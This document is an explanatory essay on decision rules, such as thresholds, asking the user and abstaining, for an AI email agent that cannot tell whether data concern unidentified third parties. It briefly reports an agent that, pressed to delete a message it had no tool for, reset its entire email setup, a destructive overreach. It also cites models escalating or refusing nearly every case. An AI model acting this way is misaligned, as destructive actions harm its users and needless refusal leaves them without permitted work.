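# Decision rules for an AI agent that cannot tell whose data an action touches

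## An agent acting on data that may concern people it has not identified

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model connected to other software, that carries out a multi-step task for someone and works out the steps itself. Berrick (2025), in *Minding Mindful Machines*, a policy brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a business that wants its sales revenue projected for the next six months. Without being told how, the agent decides that it needs the last two years' figures, fetches them with a search tool, and turns to other documents if the figures contain errors. An email or document agent works the same way inside a mailbox or shared drive. It searches, reads, summarises and drafts, and if its permissions allow, it also sends, moves and deletes.

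AI agents are designed to have wide access to personal data. Berrick suggested that they may be most useful with highly sensitive material, such as a person's email, calendar or finances. By October 2026, AP listed sorting crowded inboxes among the chores that people gladly hand over (*AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, 2026).

The *user* is the person who gives the agent its task and whose accounts it works in. Unlike the user, the other people who appear in the user's mailbox have not accepted the terms of the service and cannot switch it off.

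### Other people in the mailbox

Nearly every email involves someone besides the user, and many discuss someone who is neither the sender nor the recipient. A landlord's folders hold tenants' bank details, and a manager's hold employees' sick notes. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when an assistant designed for one user starts to involve more people. One way this happens is through emails, messages and documents that mention friends, colleagues and relatives who never use the assistant. Researchers have paid these people little attention. Of the 123 roles coded in the review, 100 belonged to people who used an assistant or dealt with its user through one, and only 8 to people present just as information. These figures describe the research literature, and the proportions in a real mailbox are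 probably closer to the reverse.

Privacy researchers use the term *interdependent privacy* to mean that one person's privacy depends on what other people decide to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a test of how language models handle such cases, traces the idea to work on social platforms, where a user who installed an app could hand over friends' details along with their own. In the best-known case, Cambridge Analytica used Facebook to collect data from people who had agreed to take a survey, and also from their friends, who had not agreed to anything. Some data involve several people directly, such as a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes. Other data, such as genetic data, concern one person but reveal something about another because the two are related or alike.

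The problem of sharing other people's data with AI predates agents. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist who gave a chatbot WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. The journalist chose which messages to share, but an agent chooses its own material and may read through years of mail to find one invoice.

The user's permission is not enough either. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on human-centred agents, gives the example of a shared calendar, which a user can let the agent read without authorising it to infer another participant's emotional state or store that participant's private information. The paper proposes that records of social events should identify the other participants and the authority that goes with each role. That seems right, but it requires the agent to know who the participants are, and often it does not.

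Someone other than the user is an *affected person* if an action touches their interests because the data it uses are about them.

### What the law calls personal data

The definition of personal data in European law can help an agent decide which data concern people. Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The quotation is from *CHAPTER I*, the copy of the text published by CNPD, Luxembourg's regulator. A natural person is a human being, not a company. A person is identifiable if someone can pick them out, directly or indirectly, by a name, a number or a location, or by facts about their body, mind, finances or social position.

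Both halves of the definition reach further than they first appear to. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators sit together, went through them in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that it adopted for public consultation in July. On its reading, information can relate to a person in any of three ways:

- By content, when it describes the person, as a medical record describes a patient.
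- By purpose, when someone uses it to evaluate or influence the person. The value of a house is a fact about a house until a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes.
- By effect, when its use could lead to different treatment of the person. A company may collect the locations of its taxis to plan better routes, and the same data show when each driver takes a break.

Identifying someone means telling them apart from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. This does not require a name. In the EDPB's example, a camera films a street where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so "the person in a black suit walking a dog" is enough to identify them.

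Whether data is personal can also depend on who holds it. If a hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute, the hospital may know exactly whose records they are while the institute has no realistic way to find out. The same extracts can then be personal data for the hospital and anonymous for the institute. Under the EDPB's approach, the chance of identification doesn't have to be zero for data to count as anonymous, but it has to be insignificant in practice.

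The definition looks stable for now. According to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Council of the EU agreed a position on 21 October 2026 that keeps the definition and adds an article on pseudonymised data, which nobody can tie to a person without extra information. Negotiations must wait until the European Parliament has its own position, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

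The legal rules on personal data only partly match the risk of harm to the people concerned. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it may not cover a user whose agent sorts private letters about a friend's divorce, although the exemption does not reduce the possible harm to the friend. Conversely, "Maria chaired the meeting" is personal data, but forwarding it will usually do Maria no harm.

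### Four doubts

An agent that comes across a name in a document can be unsure of several things, and it helps to consider them separately.

- Is this a person at all? "Sam is down again" may be about a colleague with flu or about a server.
- Which person? The message reads "tell Maria", and the address book has three Marias.
- Are the data about them? A van's service record describes a van, unless the garage uses it to judge the mechanic.
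- Would this action affect them? Moving a colleague's sick note to another folder in the same mailbox probably changes nothing for her, while mailing it to a client might.

Hussain and colleagues asked the models they tested a similar series of questions: whether the data involve several people, which people, and whether sharing would be appropriate. Every scenario in their benchmark involves several people, so a model never has to determine whether the data concern a person at all. An agent working in a real mailbox has to make that judgment because people often name software, meeting rooms and projects after each other.

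The last two doubts are the hardest to separate. If information can relate to a person through its effect, as the EDPB holds, then whether data are about someone depends partly on what happens to the data next. Separating the doubts is still useful in practice, because the agent has some control over the effect through what it does with a document, but cannot change what the document is about.

An agent can also know whose data is involved and still misjudge what its action will do. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was protecting a secret in an email. A person named Natalie asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting mail, but Natalie kept pressing, and it eventually reset its entire email set-up. The reset cut the agent off from its own mail, and someone had to reinstall the server by hand, but the message remained in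 the provider's mailbox. The paper lists the participants in the correspondence among those affected.

### From a mention to a judgement

Resolving these doubts takes a sequence of steps, whether or not the software keeps them separate.

The agent first looks for mentions of people, which include descriptions as well as names. A search for capitalised words will find "Priya" but miss "my ex", "the new analyst" and "the one who cried in the review".

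Next, the agent joins the mentions that refer to the same person. Suppose it reads in an email to the team that Priya will miss Thursday's call, in a second email that the new analyst has a hospital appointment that day, and in a third that "she" would rather nobody knew. Each email is fairly harmless alone, but together they reveal health information about a named woman who wants it kept private. The agent may wrongly merge two people into one, or split one person into two and miss what the mentions reveal together.

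Then it links the joined mentions to a known individual, such as an entry in the staff directory. This depends on having the right records. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), which tested models in shared virtual worlds rather than in email, found that two models talked about the wrong person on nearly 30 per cent of turns when they had only the speaker's profile, and on 6.5 and 8.6 per cent when they had both people's profiles.

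Finally, the agent judges the effect the planned action would have on that individual, given who receives the data and what the recipient already knows. Much of this information is not in the text, since a folder of notes rarely records what its recipient has learned elsewhere.

An error at an early step carries through to the later ones. If the agent doesn't notice the phrase "my ex", it has nobody to link and no effect to judge. The result is a *missed person*, someone who is affected but whom the agent fails to recognise, so it acts as if nobody were concerned. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, in which the agent protects, asks or stops although nobody is affected.

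For a decision, the doubts come down to one probability, p, that the action affects somebody:

p = P(a person is meant) × P(the data are about that person, if one is meant) × P(the action affects them, if both hold)

This product does not include the person's identity. If a note must be about one of two colleagues, and sending it would be equally bad for either, the agent can be certain that someone is affected while having no idea which of them it is. Identity matters when the candidates differ, for example because one of them has already told everybody what the note says, or when the agent needs to know whose permission to seek.

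### Ana, Sam and the folder of notes

Ana asks her agent to email a folder of work notes to an outside contractor. One note reads, "Sam's leave after the surgery, cover from Monday". Two of Ana's colleagues are named Sam, and so is the office scheduling system.

Most readers would guess that "surgery" refers to a colleague's operation. But suppose Ana's team jokes about the system as if it were a colleague, calling a database migration "the surgery", the downtime "leave", and the use of an older tool in the meantime "cover". The agent has seen such jokes in the folder before. Assume for now that the probability that a person is affected is p = 0.10. Whether an agent could arrive at that figure is a separate problem.

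If Sam is a person, little legal doubt remains. The note is personal data, and it is also data concerning health under the GDPR, because it reveals someone's health status. Deleting the name would not help much, because a contractor who sees one empty desk on Monday can work out who had the operation, just as the suit and the dog pick out one person on the street. The agent also cannot assume that the contractor won't identify Sam. The EDPB would treat data as personal for a transfer if they are reasonably likely to reach a recipient and nobody can rule out that the recipient has realistic means of identifying the person. Redaction therefore requires removing the whole note.

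The agent can send the folder, redact the note, ask, or hold. The downside of sending or redacting depends on whether a person is affected, which the agent does not know. Asking and holding each have the same downside either way.

| What the agent does | Loss if a person is affected | Loss if nobody is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the folder as it is | 100 | 0 |
| Redacts the note and sends the rest | 0 | 5 |
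| Asks Ana and gets a right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Holds the whole task | 8 | 8 |

These numbers, like the value of p, are illustrative rather than measured, and their units are arbitrary, so only their relative sizes matter. The 100 is the loss to Sam if an outsider learns about Sam's operation, whereas the smaller losses fall mainly on Ana and her contractor. It is so large partly because sending is an *irreversible action*, one whose effect on the affected person nobody can undo without an unacceptable loss. The 5 is the loss from a false alarm, in which the note was about the scheduling system and the contractor needed it. If Ana knows the answer and gets it right, the only loss from asking is the interruption, which is 1 in either case. Holding has a loss of 8 in either case because the contractor receives nothing, not even the notes unrelated to Sam.

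The agent could follow one of four rules. Under a *confidence threshold*, it changes what it does only when the probability that someone is affected reaches a fixed level. It can instead *ask the user*, which here means asking Ana about Sam and acting on her reply. *Abstention*, the "hold" row of the table, means not taking the action and saying why. *Over-inclusive treatment* means protecting everyone who may be affected as if they were known to be, so the agent would redact the note without first finding out who or what Sam is.

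## Acting on a confidence threshold

Ana's agent may be unable to tell from the folder alone whether Sam is a colleague or a scheduling system, but it can still work out which action would lose least on average over many similar notes. If p = 0.10 is right, one in ten of these notes affects a person. Sending them all loses an average of 10 per note, because one in ten loses 100. Redacting them all loses 4.5 per note, because nine in ten lose 5.

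That is the case for choosing the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. The case is strong because, once the losses include everything that matters about the outcomes, an agent that picks any other action accepts extra expected loss and gets nothing in return. Someone who objects has to say that p is wrong, that the losses are wrong, or that nobody should add a loss to Sam to a loss to Ana. Better numbers would answer the first two objections without changing the rule.

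With a confidence threshold, the designer does this calculation once, to find the probability at which the best action changes.

### From two losses to one number

Suppose at first that the agent can only send the folder or redact the note. Its expected losses are:

- Sending: 100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p
- Redacting: 0 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5(1 − p)

Redacting is better when 100p > 5(1 − p), which holds when p is above 5/105, or about 0.048. The agent should therefore redact at p = 0.10.

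In general, if F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a missed person, the threshold is

t = F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Here the loss from missing a person is 20 times the loss from a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/21. Doubling both losses would not change it.

The agent therefore redacts a note even though it thinks the note is 90 per cent likely to be about software. It can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. This idea is central to Elkan's account of classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In his example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

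Elkan also warned that people often fill in such loss tables incoherently. A well-known set of German loan data came with a table that listed a loss of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for refusing someone who would have defaulted. But the bank has the same cash after either refusal, so those two entries must be equal. Whoever wrote the table had counted a missed profit as a loss and measured it from a different starting point.

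Ana's table has a similar shape, since redacting loses 0 if a person is affected and 5 if nobody is. Here the difference is defensible, because the contractor needs a note about the scheduling system but not one about an operation. The contractor might still want to know about Monday's cover, but if redacting lost 2 when a person is affected, the threshold would barely move, from 5/105 to 5/103.

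### Why asking takes over the middle

Suppose the agent can also ask Ana, at a loss of 1, and that she answers correctly, which real users do not always do. Sending has a lower expected loss than asking when 100p < 1, or p < 0.01. Redacting has a lower expected loss than asking when 5(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.80. The agent therefore asks when p is between 0.01 and 0.80. At p = 0.10, the expected loss is 1 for asking, 4.5 for redacting and 10 for sending. The old threshold of 0.048 falls within the range where the agent asks, so it no longer affects the choice.

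The band opens because the agent's uncertainty is most expensive in the middle. As p rises, the expected loss from sending climbs and the expected loss from redacting falls. The two meet at 0.048, where each is about 4.76. A right answer from Ana would save the agent that much at the meeting point and less everywhere else. So any action with a fixed loss below 4.76 wins over some stretch of probabilities around the meeting point, and an action with a higher fixed loss never wins. The band narrows quickly as asking becomes more expensive:

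| Loss from asking | Agent sends below | Agent asks | Agent redacts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 | from 0.005 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.01 | from 0.01 to 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.02 | from 0.02 to 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.04 | from 0.04 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.048 | never | 0.048 |

Holding the task also has a fixed loss, but it is never the best choice because its loss of 8 is higher than the loss from redacting, whether or not a person is affected.

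The agent could also look for more evidence before it decides. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) treats language-model agents this way. Some facts that determine success, such as a file's format, are hidden at first, and the agent weighs the loss from exploring against the benefit of knowing them. Suppose that searching Ana's older mail for "surgery" has a loss of 0.1 and settles the matter half the time. Searching first and asking only if the search fails then has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, which is lower than the loss of 1 from asking straight away. A search that could not move p out of the asking band would be a waste.

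### The reject option and record linkage

The idea of a middle band is more than fifty years old. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject a case, or decline to classify it. According to *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023), Chow's system makes its best guess unless the expected loss from that guess exceeds the loss from rejecting. Chow treated all errors as equally bad, and later researchers extended the rule to errors of unequal severity.

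If there are two classes, an error loses 1 and a rejection loses c, the rule has three bands. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes them out: the system chooses one class when the probability is below c, the other when it is above 1 − c, and rejects in between. The errors open to Ana's agent are unequal, so its band is lopsided, but a single formula still gives both edges. Before acting alone, the agent needs a confidence of at least

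1 − (loss from asking / loss from the error it risks)

The agent must be 99 per cent sure (1 − 1/100) that nobody is affected before it sends, and 80 per cent sure (1 − 1/5) that somebody is affected before it redacts.

The 2020 paper also points out that a system following Chow's rule only needs to know which band a case falls in, not the exact probability. Ana's agent does the same thing at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.50, so a rough estimate will often do. The estimate has to be more precise near the lower edge, where the agent must tell half a per cent from two per cent. If it gets this wrong, Sam's note goes out without anyone being asked.

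A year before Chow's paper, Fellegi and Sunter (1969), who worked at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics, published a three-way rule in *Theory for Record Linkage*. Their problem was much closer to Ana's, since they wanted to know when two records in different files concern the same person. Their rule sorts each pair into link, non-link or possible link, and people check the possible links by hand.

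The method compares the two records field by field. For each pattern of agreement and disagreement, it takes the probability m of seeing that pattern if the records belong to the same person, and the probability u of seeing it if they don't. It links the records if the ratio m/u is above an upper cut-off, treats them as belonging to different people if it is below a lower one, and sends anything in between to manual review. Agreement on a rare name raises the ratio more than agreement on a common one, disagreement lowers it, and a missing name leaves it unchanged. If errors in the fields are independent, the logarithms of the ratios for each field can be added together. An agent that tries to match "Sam" to one of two Sams in the staff directory learns almost nothing from the first name, and much more from a leave date that fits only one of them.

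To get the probability that the records match, the agent has to multiply the ratio by the odds of a match before the comparison, then convert the resulting odds to a probability. If only one pair in 10,000 is a true match, a ratio of 50 gives a probability of about half a per cent. Even a certain match establishes only whom the note is about, not the value of p.

Fellegi and Sunter also set their cut-offs differently, by fixing the rates of false links and missed links that they would tolerate. They proved that, at those rates, their rule leaves the fewest possible pairs for manual review. They wanted to limit manual review because it is expensive, and they thought that a linkage process which leaves many pairs undecided is "of doubtful utility". If the tolerated error rates are high enough, no pairs need review. They also considered losses, as a guide to choosing the error rates.

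An office that cannot agree on how bad a leak is could instead set a maximum share of leaks among the folders its agent sends. Franc and colleagues examined two models in which the designer fixes either the tolerated risk or the share of cases that the system must handle itself. They proved that both lead to the same form of strategy as Chow's, which accepts cases below some level of expected loss and rejects those above it. People can therefore use a threshold without assigning a numerical penalty to rejection, although the error rate they tolerate implies one.

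In practice, people often set the cut-offs by judgement. Resnick (2017) describes the upper cut-off in record linkage as the score above which a pair is "almost certainly" a match, notes that this is quite indefinite, and says the value depends on human judgement and how the data will be used.

Comparing every record with every other was too much work for the computers of 1969, so Fellegi and Sunter suggested comparing only records within the same block, for example those whose surnames sound alike. All other pairs become non-links without being compared, which raises the share of missed matches. An agent that examines only sentences containing a name will similarly miss a sentence that mentions someone only as "my ex", and lowering the threshold can't help because the agent never examines that sentence.

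### Consistency, tuning and audit

Defenders of explicit thresholds claim that thresholds make decisions consistent, and the best evidence for this comes from agents that lack them. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models decisions from real data, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They also told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for cases of that kind. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human.

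DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it passed on half of its cases. The threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B it was above 100 per cent, meaning that, on the fitted line, the model would pass on more than half of its cases even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. An agent without a stated threshold therefore behaves roughly as if it had one, but nobody chose that threshold, and it may change when the provider swaps the model.

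The second claimed advantage is that a designer can tune the threshold. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tests this on a public set of 47,837 support tickets that belong in eight queues. It assigns a loss of 0 to routing a ticket correctly, 1 to passing it to a human sorter and 5 to routing it wrongly. By the formula above, a program should then route a ticket itself only if it is at least 80 per cent sure. These losses are illustrative, like Ana's. When a fairly simple trained classifier routed every ticket, the average loss was 0.763. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the average loss fell to 0.472, and wrong routings fell from 15.3 to 3.5 per cent of tickets.

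The best cut-off for this classifier was a stated confidence of 0.60 rather than 0.80, probably because it was right more often than its scores indicated. Gupta also tried 16 combinations of losses, and in 14 of them the tuned policy beat both routing everything and routing nothing. Tools for this kind of tuning are now common. The documentation of scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, includes a worked example of tuning a threshold to stated costs, using a problem from Elkan's paper.

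Tuning cannot make up for poor accuracy, though. Gupta tested eight set-ups in which a language model sorted the tickets from a prompt, and the best of them was right less than half the time. Once he had corrected their stated confidence, seven of the eight sent every ticket to a human at the 80 per cent threshold, and the eighth routed only 19 of 1,000 tickets itself. This is the correct result, because a program that is wrong so often should not act alone, but it would leave Ana with an agent that asks her about everything.

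The third advantage is that other people can check a threshold afterwards. Elkan recommended estimating probabilities first and applying the losses in a separate step, instead of changing the mix of training examples until the classifier makes the desired decisions. Gupta's program also keeps prediction, confidence, rejection and cost as "separately auditable stages". If Sam's note reaches the contractor, an auditor can look up the p that the agent recorded and the losses that applied, and see which was wrong. That is much harder if the agent weighed everything at once in a paragraph of reasoning.

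### A lunch plan and a diagnosis

A single threshold cannot be right for everything in a mailbox. Little happens if an outsider learns where Sam is having lunch, but the damage may be lasting if they learn Sam's diagnosis. An agent that redacts everything above 0.048 will strip harmless details out of half of Ana's correspondence. If the threshold is raised enough to let lunch plans through, the agent will leak diagnoses too.

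The threshold varies with M, the loss from missing a person in the case at hand, so this objection is correct only against a single global threshold. In the table below, a false alarm still has a loss of 5 and asking still has a loss of 1. The other losses are again only illustrative.

| Case | Loss if the agent misses a person | Threshold without asking | When the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, emailed to an outsider | 100 | 0.048 | from 0.01 to 0.80 |
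| Lunch plan, emailed to an outsider | 2 | 0.71 | from 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Diagnosis, moved to another folder in Ana's mailbox | 0.5 | 0.91 | never |

The last row has the same data as the first but a different action. At p = 0.10, the agent should ask before emailing the diagnosis, but should move the diagnosis between folders or email the lunch plan without asking.

In Elkan's credit card example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while one that refuses a legitimate payment annoys a customer and loses about $20. On his figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment only if the probability of fraud exceeds about 40 per cent, but the threshold for a $1,000 payment is just under 4 per cent. In *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, a message announcing a paper with Bianca Zadrozny, Elkan (2001) wrote that losses, like probabilities, differ from example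 to example, and that a program has to estimate both.

Recent work on language models uses confidence thresholds that rise with the penalty for an error. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own penalty L for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1, and refusing an answerable question loses 2. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is at least (L − 2)/(1 + L), which is 50 per cent when L is 5 and 94 per cent when L is 50.

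Of the 20 models tested, the more accurate ones did not reliably make better decisions by this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 per cent of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash only 62 per cent, yet Gemini scored higher overall because it refused more often when the question had no answer and when a mistake would have been serious. Language models set the penalties for mistakes by judging which failures would be worst, and people checked a sample, so the penalties are only as reliable as those judgements.

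The best fixed action also changes from task to task. *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (2026) assigns a loss to each action, much as Ana's table does. The model can answer, retrieve more information, defer or abstain. Always abstaining had the lowest average loss on one test of misleading images, while always answering had the lowest on two reasoning tests.

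However, being less strict with some types of data increases exposure. *ToolMinimize* (2026), a study of how agents overshare when they call other software, includes a privacy checker so strict that only 3 per cent of tasks finished. When the checker blocked only two of the most sensitive categories of data, 37 per cent finished, but the exposure score rose from 0.47 to 3.97, compared with about 14 without any protection. The checker applies fixed policies rather than a threshold on p, but the trade-off would be similar.

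A harder problem is that the agent may not know which row of the table applies. "Lunch with Sam after chemo" contains both a lunch plan and a diagnosis. Using expected loss partly addresses this. If 5 per cent of apparent lunch plans carry something as serious as a diagnosis, the average loss from missing a person is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9, and the threshold without asking falls from 0.71 to 0.42. That correction seems reasonable for a message the agent has only skimmed, but if the agent has read the message carefully, it should use what the message contains. The reply to the objection therefore works, but somebody now has to defend a whole table of numbers instead of one.

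### Keeping the comparison outside the model

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mostly against relying on a threshold written into a language-model agent's instructions, although that would be the simplest way to give the agent one. An example of such an instruction is "redact if the probability that someone is affected exceeds 5 per cent".

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty step by step. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate, but they also kept answering hard questions when the penalty far outweighed the possible reward.

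Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that models can abstain often without following a stated confidence threshold. He gave open models short factual questions and told them to abstain if their probability of being right was below the threshold. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. In a further test, he told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, but most still barely responded to the threshold.

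These were fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. Moon mentions an earlier test in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at strict thresholds they would still have scored higher by never answering. Reasoning also seems to help. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions rose from 65 to 76 per cent when it was told that an error is four times as bad as passing the case on. The share reached 87 per cent when it also reasoned for longer. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B how bad an error is had almost no effect until the model was allowed to reason.

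Training worked best. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the Qwen model to write out the expected-loss calculation, it made nearly every decision correctly, even on a kind of data it had not seen in training. But the prompt still had to supply the accuracy figure. When they removed it, the model made up a figure, usually one that was too optimistic, and used it in an otherwise correct calculation.

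It is safer to leave the comparison to ordinary software, because code always uses the model's confidence. The model supplies p, and a few lines of code look up the losses for this kind of data and this action and pick the best option. Moon tested a version of this, after correcting the models' confidence against questions with known answers. As the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, the share of questions answered fell from 46 per cent to 17 per cent and then 4 per cent, as it should.

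The agent can still apply the threshold to an inaccurate p. When Moon corrected the confidence on one set of questions and used it on another, the result at 0.75 was worse than never answering. Cut-offs on a raw score also transfer poorly. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of leaks between agents, took a cut-off of 0.72 from earlier work, found that it did worse than 0.50 on its own leak detector, and recalibrated. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study that used satellite and aerial images, found that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and that a separate threshold for each class does better. For Ana's agent, this would mean tuning the 0.01 and 0.80 thresholds independently on real cases.

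Somebody would have to label those cases by reading mail like Ana's and working out who each Sam is. The people in that mail could reasonably object to that too.

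## Asking the user

Ana can read her own mail without intruding on anybody, and she probably knows whether the "Sam" in her folder of notes is a colleague or the scheduling system. The agent could collect clues for a long time and still be less sure than she is at a glance. Asking her is also quick. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve or refuse each of an agent's actions took about eight seconds per action.

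Asking also leaves Ana in control of what the agent does in her name. She may know things that aren't in the folder, such as that the contractor drove Sam home from the hospital. If sending the folder causes trouble later, Ana will at least have chosen to send it when she could have refused.

Asking is probably the best of the four rules as long as Ana knows the answer and gives it carefully. The case for asking is weaker if she doesn't know, clicks "yes" without reading, or the decision belongs to Sam.

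### What an answer is worth

An answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Its *value of information* is the amount by which it lowers the expected loss:

value = (expected loss from the best action now) − (average expected loss from the best action after the answer)

At p = 0.10, redacting is the agent's best option without asking, and a right answer from Ana would avoid its whole expected loss of 4.5. Interrupting her adds a loss of 1, so asking saves a net 3.5. At p = 0.90, the expected loss from redacting is 0.5. Even a perfect answer can't save more than that, which is less than the loss from interrupting her, so the agent shouldn't ask.

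The same calculation can compare different questions. Asking "Is Sam a person here?" is worth the full 4.5, but asking "Which Sam is this?" is worth nothing if the disclosure would be equally bad for both colleagues, because the agent will redact the name whichever colleague Ana says it is.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language-model agents whose instructions leave something open. Their agent compares the expected gain from a question with the mental effort it requires from the user. They argue that confidence thresholds are brittle and need tuning for each task, whereas their method adapts without it. The two approaches agree for Ana's note because the band in which the agent asks comes from the same losses. Value of information is more helpful when the agent has several possible questions or when the answers may be wrong.

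### A scheduling assistant from 1999

Designers of email assistants faced this choice long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked inside the Outlook mail and calendar software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the program can take the next step.

When the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The classifier was initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on that probability and on the expected benefits and drawbacks, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

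Horvitz derived the threshold for acting the same way as the threshold for redacting Sam's note, but with utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is for the user) instead of losses. The program should act once the probability that the user wants help is high enough to give acting a higher expected utility than doing nothing.

LookOut also had rules for asking politely. It waited longer for a reply if the user seemed more likely to want help, and if no reply came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Horvitz recommended "doing less" but getting it right when a program is unsure. For Ana's agent, that might mean sending the other notes while it waits for her answer about Sam.

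The analogy is limited because LookOut's utilities all measured what was good for the user, and its worst mistake was an unwanted calendar window. With Ana's folder, the question interrupts Ana, but a wrong answer hurts Sam. Ana therefore has some reason to answer quickly and little reason to answer carefully.

An unanswered question is also riskier for Ana's agent than it was for LookOut, where nothing happened if the user ignored it. Ana's agent still has to deliver a folder. If she never replies, it should redact the note, which is its best option without her at p = 0.10. It shouldn't treat her silence as approval.

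### Approval before irreversible steps

In its August guidance, *Protecting Personal Data Privacy in the Use of Agentic AI*, Hong Kong's privacy regulator, PCPD (2026), recommends that organisations keep a "human-in-the-loop", a person with final control, when an agent's decisions may significantly affect individuals. That person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as sending personal data to third parties or permanently deleting it. The amount of supervision should depend on how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can reverse the operation, and how it could affect the people concerned.

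Emailing Sam's note to a contractor fits this description well. The regulator's advice implies that a person should approve the email before the agent sends it, even if the agent is fairly sure that Sam is software, because the agent could be wrong and nobody can take the email back.

The same guidance also shows why the user's approval may not be enough. Hong Kong law forbids using personal data for a new purpose without the consent of the *data subject*, the person the data are about. The regulator applies this rule to private users of agents as well as to organisations. If Sam told Ana about the operation so that she could arrange cover, sending the note to an outsider for an unrelated reason may be a new purpose, and only Sam can consent to it.

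Ana can tell the agent who or what Sam is, and she may well be the best available source for that. She can also give permission, but her permission covers only her own interests and whatever her employer has authorized her to decide. An agent that asks "Shall I send this?" combines the factual question with the request for permission, and may treat a reply that settles neither as if it settled both.

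### When Ana does not know or gets it wrong

So far Ana has always given a right answer. Suppose instead that she inherited the folder from a predecessor and sometimes says she doesn't know. The agent then redacts, having interrupted her for nothing. If this happens a fifth of the time, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1.9 at p = 0.10, compared with 4.5 for redacting straight away. Asking has the lower expected loss unless she doesn't know in more than about 78 per cent of cases.

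Wrong answers are more harmful. Suppose that Ana wrongly clears 20 per cent of the cases in which somebody is affected. She glances at the question, assumes that the note is the usual joke about the scheduling system, and tells the agent to go ahead. The expected loss from asking is then

1 + 0.20 × 100 × p = 1 + 20p

Asking is better than sending when 1 + 20p < 100p, or p > 0.0125. It is better than redacting when 1 + 20p < 5(1 − p), or p < 0.16. The band in which the agent should ask shrinks from 0.01–0.80 to 0.0125–0.16. The table shows other error rates, which are as illustrative as the losses:

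| Affected cases that Ana wrongly clears | Expected loss from asking at p = 0.10 | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | from 0.01 to 0.80 |
| 5 per cent | 1.5 | from 0.011 to 0.40 |
| 20 per cent | 3 | from 0.0125 to 0.16 |
| 35 per cent | 4.5 | from 0.015 to 0.10 |
| 50 per cent | 6 | from 0.02 to 0.073 |
| 80 per cent | 9 | never |

The lower edge hardly moves, because most notes near it really are about software and Ana has few chances to make the serious mistake. The upper edge falls quickly. Even an error rate of 5 per cent halves it, because each wrongly cleared note loses 100 while redacting a harmless one loses only 5. (The table leaves out the opposite mistake, in which Ana has a note about the system redacted. That would make asking slightly worse again.)

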